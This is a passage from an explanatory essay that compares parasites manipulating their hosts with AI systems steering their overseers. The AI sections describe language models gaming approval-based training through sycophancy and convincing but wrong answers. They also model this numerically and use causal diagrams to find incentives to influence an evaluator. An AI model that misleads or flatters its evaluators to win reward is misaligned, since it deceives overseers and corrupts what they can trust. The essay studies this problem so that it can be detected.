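# What host manipulation by parasites teaches about AI systems steering their overseers

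## Parasites that change their hosts' behaviour, and AI systems that influence their overseers

Some parasites change how the animals they live in behave, which helps the parasites survive or spread. Hairworms, a well-known example, live and mate in water as adults but grow inside land insects such as crickets. Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms*, describe how a young water insect swallows the worm's larva, carries it onto land when the insect matures, and is eaten by a cricket. Once the worm is fully grown, the cricket enters water, which healthy crickets avoid, and the worm comes out to find a mate. Thomas (2002), in *Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?*, reports nine insect species doing this at an open-air swimming pool. Nobody yet fully knows how the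 worm causes this behaviour. The worm's exit does not in itself kill the host, and Ponton, Otálora-Luna and colleagues (2011), in *Water-seeking behavior in worm-infected crickets and reversibility of parasitic manipulation*, note that crickets that do not drown can live for several months afterwards.

AI systems can also influence people, including those who train and check them. Suppose a language model, a program that writes text, is rewarded whenever a person approves of its answer. The person cannot check every claim, so some answers win approval because they sound right. Training then makes the model better at sounding right, which overlaps with being right but is a different skill. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or the model planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists approval, clicks and watch time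 among the kinds of feedback that a system could game by manipulating the people who give it.

The comparison is useful mainly because biologists have already argued at length about how to tell real influence from behaviour that only resembles it. It has limits, though; hairworms reproduce, for example, unlike language models. Thomas, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts*, recount that early researchers tended to assume that any odd behaviour in an infected animal benefited the parasite, without testing other explanations. Standards became stricter late in the twentieth century. Anyone who sees a model flatter its user and concludes that training on approval must be the cause risks making the early researchers' mistake.

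### What counts as host manipulation

Host manipulation is a change in a host's behaviour or appearance that a parasite causes and that raises the parasite's fitness (its success in leaving descendants) beyond what it would gain from ordinary exploitation, which is living in the host and feeding on it. This definition follows *Behavior out of control* (Hafer-Hahmann, 2019). A worm that makes a fish thin is exploiting it. If the worm breeds inside birds and also makes the fish swim near the surface, where birds catch it, the worm is manipulating the fish, because the change in behaviour helps the worm reproduce in a way that feeding alone would not. The biologist Richard Dawkins calls this the extended phenotype, meaning the effects of an organism's genes outside its own body, including those on another organism's behaviour.

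Many changes in infected animals are by-products. They result from illness or from the host's own response, and natural selection did not favour them for their benefit to the parasite. Thomas and colleagues point out that biologists use the word "by-product" for several different things. Some by-products are pathology that helps neither host nor parasite. Others help the parasite by coincidence, as when an infected animal needs more food, spends longer looking for it and so meets more predators. A trait that evolved for another reason can also happen to benefit the parasite. For example, a parasite may settle in the host's nervous system because the immune system attacks it less there, and disturb the host's behaviour as a side effect.

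A host's own response to infection can benefit the host and still look like manipulation. Heil (2016), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, asks whether a person with a cold sneezes to get rid of the germs or because the germs are using the sneeze to spread. Watching the sneeze will not answer the question. Jensen, Weidner and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation*, use the word "compensation" for changes in a host that make up for some of the harm of infection. Their mathematical model has young fish infected by a parasite that drains energy but cannot manipulate its host. Such a fish may do best to feed more boldly, which would also help any parasite whose next host is the fish's predator.

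Authors disagree about whether manipulation must hurt the host. Jensen and colleagues include harm in their definition, and Heil wants evidence both that the host loses fitness and that the parasite's genes control the change. Hafer-Hahmann's definition doesn't require harm, although she expects the host nearly always to lose something. Her wider definition seems the better one to work with. Some parasites keep their host safer until they are ready to move on, and it would be odd to call them manipulators only once they start to harm it. Under the wider definition, researchers can measure the host's losses separately from deciding whether the parasite manipulates it.

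The wider definition doesn't separate manipulation from by-products of infection that happen to help the parasite, since these also raise its fitness. Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, therefore distinguishes active manipulation, in which the parasite produces a specific signal that directs the host, from passive manipulation, in which infection merely sets off a response the host already had. Passive manipulation is a by-product, at least at first, but if a sick host's behaviour regularly carries parasites to their next host, selection can favour the parasites that provoke more of it. Starks suggests that active manipulation may often have started this way.

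### What parasites gain

Biologists have studied transmission, the parasite's passage to its next host, more than any other function of manipulation. Many parasites depend on trophic transmission, in which a particular predator must eat the current host. *Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) describes a roundworm that lives in tropical ants. The ant's black abdomen turns bright red, and the ant climbs in among red berries and holds its abdomen up. Fruit-eating birds, the worm's final host, may then mistake it for a berry. Other parasites spread by bite or in body fluids, and a useful change for them might be a mosquito that visits more people in a night, or a dog with rabies that bites.

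Some parasites need to reach a new place more than they need a new host. The hairworm, for example, must reach water to breed. Del Giudice also describes how bees carrying the larvae of a parasitic fly leave the hive, fly far away and die, after which the larvae come out ready for their next stage of growth.

A host can also serve as a bodyguard. Some wasp larvae grow inside a caterpillar, then leave it to form cocoons. The dying caterpillar stays curled over the cocoons and thrashes its head, which keeps predators away. Other wasps parasitise spiders, which then weave a special web that shelters the wasps' young.

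Brood parasites, such as cuckoos, leave their young for another species to raise. A cuckoo chick influences its foster parent through what that bird sees and hears, without entering its body. Del Giudice leaves such cases out of his survey because his subject is chemical attack on the brain. They may be the closest comparison to AI, though, since a language model can influence its overseer only through what the overseer reads.

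### How an AI model learns from judgements

Developers usually train a language model in stages, first adjusting it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. No judge rates the model's output at this stage, but the model still picks up the habits of the people who wrote the text. Carroll and colleagues note that these include persuasive and manipulative habits.

Training on feedback comes afterwards. In a common version, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, developers fit a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They set the scores so that they predict the choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the usual formula is

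P(the person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either one. If A scores one point higher, the person should pick it about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much.

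The score predicts what a judge will like. Suppose that raters approve 70% of answers written in a confident tone and 50% of those written in a cautious one, and that both kinds are equally accurate. Training will push the model towards a confident tone. The approval rate will rise even if accuracy doesn't change, so anyone who looks only at approval will see an improvement.

The judge may also be another AI model. Developers use model judges because they are cheap and can grade far more answers than people can. In other cases there is no judge to influence. For example, a program that checks a mathematical proof accepts or rejects it regardless of its tone. A model can still exploit faults in an automatic check, but that is a different problem from influencing a judge.

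An overseer is any person or model that judges, corrects or approves an AI system's work. Examples include an engineer who reviews a model's code before it goes into a product and a monitoring program that checks a model's output for signs of trouble. An evaluator is an overseer whose judgement serves as the training signal, so only an evaluator's mistakes directly affect what the model learns. A user who asks for advice and then clicks a thumbs-up is an evaluator if the company later trains on that click.

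### Steering, with or without intent

Steering means changing an overseer's beliefs, judgements or actions in a way that serves the system's training objective or goal and not the overseer's purpose. A model that changes a reviewer's mind by pointing out a real error is not steering, because the reviewer wanted to know about errors. Hiding the error in confident prose to win the reviewer's approval is steering. Sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or in their interests, is probably the most familiar form.

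Carroll and colleagues distinguish possible meanings of AI manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal diagram, with arrows running from the system's choices, through the things those choices affect, to the reward. If a path from choice to reward passes through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs.

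When an evaluator's judgement sets an AI system's reward, the system always has an incentive to influence that judgement. The incentive alone is weak evidence of steering, because honest good work also earns reward through the evaluator's judgement. A system may also fail to act on the incentive because it had too little training, too little ability, or little power to influence people.

For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One definition they review counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them by the system's own standards. To apply that definition, a researcher needs to know how the system represents the world and what it values, and both are hard to determine in a language model. Partly for this reason, our definition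 of steering doesn't require intent. This also makes the term consistent with biology, where researchers don't assume that a parasitic fungus has plans. Selection can produce effective influence without a planner, and training on reward presumably can too.

Intent still matters, because a system that plans could change its methods when the overseer changes theirs, whereas a habit left over from training might stop working. But intent is a separate question, to investigate after establishing that steering took place. Steering doesn't have to be covert either, since people can know that flattery works on them and still give the flatterer a higher mark.

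### Three questions to ask of any case

When a parasitic worm seems to change its host's behaviour, or a language model its overseer's, the same three questions apply: whether it caused the change, who or what benefits, and whether that benefit shaped the influence. A confident answer to one does not settle the others.

Showing that a parasite changed its host's behaviour is difficult because infected animals may have been unusual before the infection. Heil raises this problem about *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that breeds in cats. Infected males often have high testosterone, but males with high testosterone may take more risks and so catch the parasite more often. Researchers can address this by choosing which animals to infect. Coates and colleagues fed some crickets snails that carried hairworm larvae and fed others clean snails. Ponton and colleagues, by contrast, collected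 uninfected crickets in a forest and infected ones on the concrete around it, so the two groups differed in where they had been living as well as in whether they were infected. The same problem arises with AI. A reviewer who approved a model's report might have done so without the model's influence, and only a comparison with similar reviewers who saw something else can show what effect the model had.

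It matters who benefits from a change in behaviour, and how much. *Toxoplasma* also infects people, and Thomas and colleagues observe that any resulting change in human behaviour is of no apparent value to the parasite, because cats do not normally eat people. Making a host easier to catch also doesn't help a parasite if the wrong predator eats the host. For AI systems, it is difficult to say what counts as a benefit. A model's reward may go up, the company may keep more customers, or the model may get closer to some goal of its own, if it has one. Any of these can happen without the others, so a claim that "the system benefits" is too vague to test until someone says which one they mean.

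Influence counts as manipulation, rather than a by-product, when its benefit to the influencer shaped it. One suggested shortcut is to check whether the parasite gains or loses from the change, as in *Survival of the feces*, a 2018 study of lungworms in cane toads. A loss is evidence against manipulation, but a gain is not enough to establish it. Heil calls a gain necessary but not sufficient, and Starks writes that "benefit is not mechanism". Evolutionary history provides better evidence. *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects* (Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) notes that hairworms and mermithid nematodes, a separate group, both drive insects to water and appear to have evolved the ability independently. Independent evolution would make coincidence a less plausible explanation.

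An AI model may influence its overseers because it was trained on approval. It may also have copied the habit from human writing, much as a parasite can inherit a trait from an ancestor that lived in different hosts. Or the cause may lie mostly with the overseer, who trusts fluent prose from any source. These causes call for different remedies, since changing the reward will do little about a habit learned from human writing.

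### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can show that influencing another party would benefit the influencer under stated conditions, and what would remove that benefit, but they cannot show that any real worm or program does it. Laboratory experiments are the best evidence of cause, and some can also separate the parasite from the host's response. Starks describes wasps that carried a short sterile nylon thread in place of a parasite. If such wasps behave like infected ones, a living parasite's signals are not necessary for that behaviour. Studies of mechanism are often less decisive. In *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018) complain that most such studies never connect the parasite to the bodily changes they report in the host.

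Field tests give evidence on whether a change in behaviour benefits the parasite, because they can measure whether the predator it needs to reach catches more infected animals. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, better show how large and general the changes are, but still leave uncertain which changes are manipulation and which are by-products of infection. Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, combined 207 studies of parasitic worms and counted any change in behaviour that could plausibly help transmission, because researchers do not agree on how to identify true manipulation.

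Evidence about hosts, by contrast, concerns countermeasures, which are traits or practices that make manipulation fail, make it harder or reduce its harm. Researchers can compare host populations that have long lived with a parasite with populations that have not, or breed hosts for resistance and see what changes. In field experiments on cuckoos and their hosts, they can alter an egg or a chick and watch what the foster parents do. Such work can reveal an arms race, in which each party repeatedly adapts to the other, though populations may also differ for reasons unrelated to the parasite.

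In training experiments on AI models, a researcher can train the same starting model twice, change only the reward, and compare the results. This directly tests whether the reward shaped the model's influence on its evaluators, which is probably harder to do with parasites. However, the task and the evaluators may be unlike those at a company. In controlled trials, researchers randomly assign people or model judges to see different AI outputs. This can show whether, and by how much, the output changed a judgement, but not how the model came to write that way. Case reports and usage data come from real use. They can show that something happens outside the laboratory and, with good records, roughly how often, but they rarely include the comparison needed to establish the cause.

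## Models of when influencing another's behaviour pays

Selection favours genes for their effects, and Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that these effects can extend beyond the body of the animal that carries the genes. Beavers that build better dams leave more young, so selection can improve dams just as it improves teeth. The same reasoning applies to parasites. If a gene variant in a hairworm makes crickets slightly more likely to enter water, worms with the variant find mates more often, and the variant spreads. The cricket's leap is then a trait of the worm, just as the worm's body shape is.

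Dawkins also discussed snails infected with flukes, a group of parasitic flatworms. These snails sometimes have thicker shells than healthy snails. A thicker shell helps a snail survive but leaves it fewer resources for reproduction, and selection on the snail's own genes should already have produced a reasonable balance between the two. The fluke needs the snail alive but gains nothing from the snail's young, so the best shell for the fluke is thicker than the best shell for the snail. A fluke gene that makes the snail put more resources into its shell can therefore spread even though the snail reproduces less.

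This argument requires only that parasites differ genetically in how they affect their hosts, and that some of these effects help them reproduce. It doesn't imply that every parasite will manipulate its host. A worm that makes chemicals to act on its host's brain has fewer resources left for growth and eggs, and a host that behaves oddly may attract a predator in which the worm can't reproduce. Mathematical models compare such losses with the benefits of manipulation.

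### The right predator and the wrong one

Take a parasite that must pass from its present host into one particular kind of predator. Let a be the daily rate at which the right predator eats such hosts, b the rate at which wrong predators eat them, and u the rate at which they die of anything else. The parasite dies in a wrong predator, which biologists therefore call a dead end. If the rates stay constant, the parasite's chance of reaching its next host is the right predator's share of all deaths:

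chance = a / (a + b + u)

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Manipulation reduces this parasite's fecundity, the number of offspring it can produce, by 30%. The last column is the chance multiplied by the remaining fecundity.

| | a | b | u | Chance of reaching the next host | Chance × remaining fecundity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
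| Manipulation doubles a | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Manipulation doubles a and b | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Only the change that attracts just the right predator gains the parasite more than it loses by manipulating. Doubling both rates raises its chance of transmission, but not by enough to make up for that loss. In general, manipulation raises the chance of transmission only if it multiplies a by more than it multiplies the total death rate.

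Untargeted manipulation can meet that condition, because some of the hosts that predators now catch would otherwise have died of something else. But the chance cannot rise above a/(a + b), which is 0.40 here, however conspicuous the host becomes. Tripling both rates would raise the chance to 0.30, or 0.21 after the cost, which is slightly better than not manipulating. So untargeted manipulation may be good enough if it has a strong effect and costs no more than a weaker method.

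Real cases probably fall between the two lower rows of the table. *Host manipulation by parasites in the world of dead-end predators* reports on a thorny-headed worm, *Acanthocephalus lucii*, that changes the colour and hiding behaviour of isopods, small relatives of the woodlouse. Researchers offered infected and uninfected isopods to perch, in which the worm breeds, and to dragonfly larvae, in which it dies. Both predators ate more of the infected isopods, but the increase was larger for perch. In the formula, a larger increase for perch favours manipulation, though the net benefit also depends on how often isopods meet each predator in a lake and on how much of the worm's resources the manipulation uses.

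A parasite could also gain by making wrong predators less successful. The review *When trophically-transmitted parasites combine predation enhancement with predation suppression to optimize their transmission* describes parasites that change their host's behaviour in ways that reduce the risk from non-hosts. In the illustration, removing wrong predators altogether would raise the chance from 0.20 to 0.29. If doing so reduced fecundity by 30%, the parasite would only break even. The benefit should be greater where wrong predators do most of the killing.

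### Keeping the host alive until the parasite is ready

The formula assumes that the parasite can survive in its next host whenever the predator eats its current host. A young larva usually can't, so the right predator is as deadly to it as the wrong one. At that stage, selection should favour predation suppression, meaning manipulation that makes predators less likely to eat the host. Predation enhancement, which makes the right predator more likely to eat the host, benefits the parasite only once the larva can establish itself in the next host.

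*When to Go* (Hammerschmidt, Koch and colleagues, 2009) combines a model of this timing with experimental data on the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*, which moves from a copepod, a tiny crustacean, into a fish. Each extra day in the copepod improves the larva's prospects in a fish but adds to the risk that the copepod dies first. The best time to move balances the two. If 5% of copepods die each day, for example, waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as it raises the larva's chance of establishing itself in a fish by a little more than 5% of its present value. Suppression lowers the death rate and so makes waiting less risky. In the experiments, infected copepods switched from suppression to enhancement at about the best time.

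De Vries and van Langevelde conclude in *Two different strategies of host manipulation allow parasites to persist* that suppression might have evolved more often than biologists assume. If they are right, anyone who looks only for reckless hosts will miss a good deal of manipulation, because a host that hides unusually well doesn't look like a victim.

### Parasites that share a host

A parasite that shares its host with others faces a further problem. When the predator eats the host, every parasite inside moves on, including any that did nothing to bring this about. Vickery and Poulin (2009), in *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites*, used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much effort selection would then favour. They had flukes mainly in mind. Suppose that N parasites share a host and each gives up a fraction x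 of its future reproduction in order to manipulate. With e for the efficiency of manipulation and p for the chance of transmission without any, each parasite's fitness W is

W = (1 − x − N/K) × (p + eNx)

The first bracket is what the parasite has left for reproduction after manipulating the host and competing with other parasites for the host's resources. K sets how many parasites the host can support, so a larger K means weaker competition. The second bracket is the chance of transmission, and every parasite's effort contributes to it.

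For a parasite alone in its host and without competition, the equation simplifies to W = (1 − x)(p + ex). This is largest when x = 1/2 − p/(2e), so selection never favours giving up more than half of future reproduction. It favours no manipulation if p is at least as large as e, because the host is then likely enough to reach the right predator without help.

For groups, Vickery and Poulin looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a level of effort that no rare mutant with a different level can beat once all the parasites have adopted it. This level depends heavily on how closely related the parasites are. If p is zero and there is no competition, five unrelated parasites each give up a sixth of their reproduction, while five clones each give up half, as a lone parasite would. The clones give up more because each one's sacrifice benefits copies of its own genes.

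The five unrelated parasites together still manipulate their host more strongly than a lone parasite would, since five sixths is more than a half. Competition can reverse this. With K = 10, the lone parasite gives up 45% of its reproduction, while the five unrelated parasites give up about 8% each, or 42% in all, so the host with more parasites is manipulated slightly less.

The result that competition reduces effort depends on an assumption about how a parasite's losses combine. Vickery and Poulin tried several mathematical forms of competition, and effort fell in each, but in all of them a parasite's losses from crowding made it less worthwhile to put anything into manipulation. They also tried a version in which the losses from crowding and manipulation are independent, so that crowding takes the same proportion from every parasite however much it puts into manipulation. Competition then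 had no effect on effort. Deciding which version fits a real worm would require measuring how crowding and manipulation together affect the number of its eggs.

Manipulating the host can also harm only one of the parasites inside it. A single *Dicrocoelium* fluke attaches to an ant's brain, and the ant then clings to the tip of a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it. That fluke dies, while the others in the ant's body go on to infect the sheep. Vickery and Poulin think it very likely that all the flukes in one ant are clones, though genetic tests had not yet confirmed this. If chance determines which fluke ends up at the brain, each faces the same risk of dying this way when it enters the ant, and Vickery and Poulin's model may still apply.

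None of these models allows the host to evolve in response, as real hosts do. *Evolutionary Resolution of Manipulation Conflict* (2014) lists outcomes that mathematical theory allows when both sides can evolve. Resistance may eliminate the manipulated behaviour, or manipulation may maintain it in full. The behaviour may also settle between what is best for the host and what is best for the parasite, or manipulation and resistance may cycle endlessly. The outcome depends on how much fitness each side loses. A host may tolerate some manipulation because resisting would reduce its fitness more, and its behaviour is then partly its own adaptation and only partly the parasite's extended phenotype.

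### When approval is the payoff

A similar calculation works for a language model that learns from an evaluator's approval. Let q be the share of its answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the evaluator approves, and w the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. Then

approval = q × h + (1 − q) × w

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the model is right 60% of the time and that the evaluator approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The approval rate is then 0.54 + 0.12, or 66%. If training makes the model right 65% of the time, approval rises by 3 points to 69%. If training leaves accuracy at 60% but makes wrong answers convincing enough that the evaluator approves half of them, approval rises by 8 points to 74%. Accuracy would have to rise to about 73% to have the same effect.

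Approval does not always reward persuasion more than accuracy. An extra point of accuracy adds 0.6 of a point of approval, while an extra point on w adds only 0.4. Persuasion raised approval more because it changed by 20 points and accuracy by five. The result depends on whether training can more easily change accuracy or persuasion. If the model could readily learn to get the task right, accuracy may well improve first. On a task at the edge of its ability, making mistakes sound better is probably the easier way to gain approval, and an evaluator is also likely to have most trouble spotting mistakes on such tasks.

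Progress on either route also reduces the gain from the other. The reward for accuracy depends on h − w, the gap between how often right and wrong answers win approval. Once the evaluator approves half of the wrong answers, that gap has shrunk from 60 points to 40, and each further point of accuracy adds a third less approval than before. If the evaluator approved wrong answers as often as right ones, greater accuracy would add no approval. A model that is right 95% of the time has few wrong answers left to disguise, so raising w by 20 points would add only one point of approval.

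Manipulating a host can reduce a parasite's fecundity. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are the limited amount of training, the penalty that stops the model from changing too much, and whatever it loses when an evaluator catches a convincing mistake. Developers set the first two and can influence the third. In some training experiments, models still learned to mislead their evaluators, so these constraints are not always strong enough to prevent it.

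### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The calculation above only works if someone has already noticed that persuasion leads to approval. Carroll and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which help to find such routes before anyone has numbers for them. Each node stands for a decision by the system, a relevant fact about the world, or the utility that training optimises. An incentive is a path of arrows from a decision to the utility.

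For the model in the example, two such paths are:

- answer → whether it is right → evaluator's belief → approval
- answer → how convincing it sounds → evaluator's belief → approval

A diagram with a single node for the evaluator's belief would show an incentive to influence that belief, but would not separate informing the evaluator from misleading them. Adding a node for "how convincing it sounds" shows the misleading path separately. To remove the incentive to influence the evaluator's belief, developers could reward the model for matching an answer key that it cannot affect. The model would still be rewarded for being right.

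Diagrams can also show how a system's incentives depend on the period it optimises over. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts a person sees. Today's post may change the person's tastes, and those tastes affect whether tomorrow's post earns a click. A system that optimises the sum of its rewards over many days therefore has an incentive to change the person's tastes. A system that optimises only today's reward does not, because no path in the diagram leads from today's post through tomorrow's tastes to today's click. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, though it might over many.

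Designers who find that a system has an incentive to influence a person can try to remove the incentive or hide it. To remove it, they can restrict what the system is able to affect or heavily penalise influence. To hide it, they can have the system optimise as if its outputs had no effect on the person. The outputs can still affect the person, so hiding the incentive presumably works only for as long as the system acts on that false assumption.

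The diagrams depend on someone's choice of nodes, and it isn't obvious where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin, or that an AI system would represent the two separately. A diagram of the reward also misses habits that a model copied from manipulative text, so Carroll and colleagues want analysts to consider the whole training set-up. They note that a system with random settings could, with extremely low probability, be highly manipulative without any incentive, but they expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

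Incentive is only one of four proposed axes of manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. One possible test for intent is to change the situation so that the system's usual way of influencing people no longer works. If the system adapts and keeps its influence, that looks more like planning than habit.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It matters because people cannot consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. Asking them whether they noticed is unreliable, since they may misunderstand how the system works and the question may prompt them to say yes.

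Judging whether a system harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the right comparison is hard to choose. The person's state before using the system is the wrong baseline, because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as learning something from the news. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how the person would have changed without the system. Some questionable kinds of influence are also not clearly harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors by relying on people's inertia, and people disagree about whether this wrongs anyone.

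In the approval example, only the incentive follows from the numbers. The model could win approval for wrong answers without planning to, the evaluator might or might not realise it, and the harm would depend on how someone used the answer.

### From possible to common

We can't tell how many parasites manipulate their hosts just from knowing when manipulation would benefit them. Selection can only favour abilities that arise, and Vickery and Poulin set aside any genetic limits on manipulation. They also observe that some parasites can't manipulate their hosts, even though close relatives can.

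Lists of known manipulators don't supply the missing figure either. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) note that a 1988 review named 27 parasitic worms that manipulate their hosts, and that by 2002 the examples filled a book. A longer list may only reflect more searching, and it leaves out parasites that nobody has studied. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites: A Look Back Before Moving Forward*, suspect that studies that find no manipulation are less likely to be published. They counted 138 pairings of host and parasitic worm that researchers had examined for manipulation, and found that only 26 had been tested for whether predators catch more of the infected hosts. For most of the pairings, then, nobody had measured the formula's a and b. They also complain that recent experiments rarely test the main predictions of recent theory.

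The 90% and 30% in the approval example are also made up, but the real values are easier to measure. Researchers can show evaluators answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, and record h and w before and after training. If w rose while q stayed the same, the model would have become more convincing without becoming more accurate. A causal diagram cannot replace that measurement, because it would contain the same path whether the model misled its evaluator once in a million answers or in every second answer.

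## Laboratory experiments on how parasites change behaviour

Mathematical models include the drawbacks and effects of manipulation but leave out how a parasite changes its host's behaviour. Biologists have studied this in the laboratory, where they can inject a venom, delete a gene or choose which animals to infect. The parasites' known or suspected methods range from a sting directly into the nervous system to a worm that may only make its host hungry. Less direct methods are generally harder to distinguish from by-products of infection.

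### Venom in the cockroach's head

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, stings a cockroach first in the thorax, which briefly paralyses the front legs, and then in the head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour. For several days afterwards it rarely starts walking, though it isn't paralysed and can still swim, fly and turn itself over. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a nest, lays an egg on it and seals it in, and the larva later eats it alive. *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom* describes how the stung cockroach doesn't react when the wasp breaks off both its antennae and drinks from the stumps.

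Researchers had already tracked radioactive wasp venom to two clusters of nerve cells in the cockroach's head, the brain and a smaller ganglion below it. In *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*, Gal and Libersat (2010) tested the venom's effect on each. They injected venom milked from wasps into the lower ganglion of five unstung cockroaches. These cockroaches walked for an average of 0.1 minutes in an unfamiliar arena and fled 1.5 cm when touched, compared with 7 minutes and 27 cm for cockroaches injected with saline. Cockroaches stung by a wasp behaved much like those injected with venom. Venom injected into the brain did not reduce walking and may have increased it.

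This evidence is unusually direct because the parasite's own product reproduced the behaviour without the parasite. Gal and Libersat also removed the lower ganglion from some cockroaches and offered them to wasps. The head sting then lasted more than three minutes on average instead of 39 seconds, as if the wasp were searching for the missing ganglion. Cutting the ganglion's nerves to the thorax but leaving it in place did not lengthen the sting. Nerve cells in the ganglion fired about half as often in stung cockroaches as in unstung ones.

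Later work suggests the brain matters more than these results implied. Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*, note that about 80% of the venom goes into the brain, mostly in and around the central complex, which helps control walking. They injected venom into the central complex while recording from its nerve cells. Activity dropped for about ten minutes, recovered for up to 25 minutes, then fell again and stayed low for up to two hours. In stung cockroaches, the nerve cells that carry signals from the head to the legs were also less active.

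Rana and colleagues also identify a problem with an earlier experiment, in which Gal and Libersat stopped cockroaches from walking by injecting procaine, a local anaesthetic, into the lower ganglion. Signals from the brain pass through that ganglion, so the procaine would have blocked them too. This problem doesn't explain why venom injected into the brain in 2010 failed to reduce walking. One possible explanation is that the injections reached different parts of the brain, since some promote walking and others inhibit it.

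Some of the sting's effects may not be manipulation. The venom contains a substance similar to dopamine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to each other, and injecting dopamine into an unstung cockroach makes it groom. *Lessons in Mind Control* (2017), Herbison's review of molecular mechanisms, considers the idea that grooming keeps the cockroach in place until the rest of the venom takes effect. But grooming could equally be a side effect of a substance that has some other use, or none. So even in one of the best-understood cases, knowing what causes a behaviour does not show whether the parasite benefits from it.

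### A viral gene and the climbing caterpillar

Gypsy moth caterpillars feed among the leaves at night and spend the day hidden in bark crevices or on the ground. Those infected with a certain baculovirus, a type of insect virus, climb to the top of the tree shortly before they die. Their bodies then liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which the rain spreads.

Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, suspected that a viral gene called *egt* makes infected caterpillars die high up. The gene codes for an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. They infected caterpillars with two natural strains of the virus, two strains in which *egt* no longer worked, and two in which they had put the gene back. Each caterpillar lived in a tall bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb. Caterpillars infected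 with a natural strain died high up. Those infected with a strain lacking a working *egt* behaved similarly at first, but late in the infection they returned to the bottom and died there. Caterpillars infected with the restored strains died high up, so accidental damage elsewhere in the virus is unlikely to have caused the difference.

The experiment showed that, as Dawkins had argued, a gene in one organism can affect the behaviour of another, but it did not show how. Hoover and colleagues mention that caterpillars with less moulting hormone might simply be less ill, and so able to look for leaves for longer.

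Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, deleted *egt* from a different virus, which infects the beet armyworm. Caterpillars with the altered virus again died low down, but they also died sooner, after about 65 hours on average instead of 74. In the climbing experiment, almost all of them had died by the time the others started to climb, 52 hours after infection. The beet armyworm virus therefore needs *egt* at least to keep its host alive until the climb. Han and colleagues think other viral genes probably help cause the climbing itself.

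They also made a virus that lacked only the signal to start building the EGT protein. Caterpillars infected with it also died early and low down, so the effect probably depends on the protein itself rather than on something else encoded in the same stretch of DNA. In earlier work, members of the team had found that infected caterpillars died at the top of a jar lit from above and at the bottom of one lit from below. The virus may therefore make caterpillars move towards light, which in a forest usually means upwards.

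The behaviour of infected gypsy moth caterpillars may have another explanation. The caterpillars normally climb down to moult, and the viral gene *egt* suppresses moulting. Han and colleagues suggest that caterpillars infected with the natural virus stay in the treetops because they never begin to moult, while those infected with a virus lacking *egt* climb down to moult and die there. If so, *egt* stops gypsy moth caterpillars from coming down rather than making them climb.

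In other caterpillars, deleting *egt* does not affect climbing. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* lists the silkworm virus among those whose hosts behave the same with or without the gene.

| Virus | Caterpillar | Effect of deleting *egt* |
|---|---|---|
| Gypsy moth virus | Gypsy moth | Dies low down instead of high up |
| Beet armyworm virus | Beet armyworm | Dies before climbing would start |
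| AcMNPV, which infects several species | Beet armyworm, cabbage looper | Still dies high up |
| Silkworm virus | Silkworm | No change in behaviour |

The table includes two viruses that infect the beet armyworm. One needs *egt* to make the insect die high up and the other doesn't, so there is no general rule about what the gene does, even within a single host species.

Some baculoviruses also make caterpillars wander more, which involves a different gene, *ptp*. Deleting it from AcMNPV reduces wandering but does not change the height at which the caterpillars die. *Lessons in Mind Control* urges caution about this gene too, because deleting it may weaken the virus in general, and that alone could explain the reduced wandering. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the gene's product in the caterpillar and find out what it does there.

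### A fungus around the muscles and a worm in the body cavity

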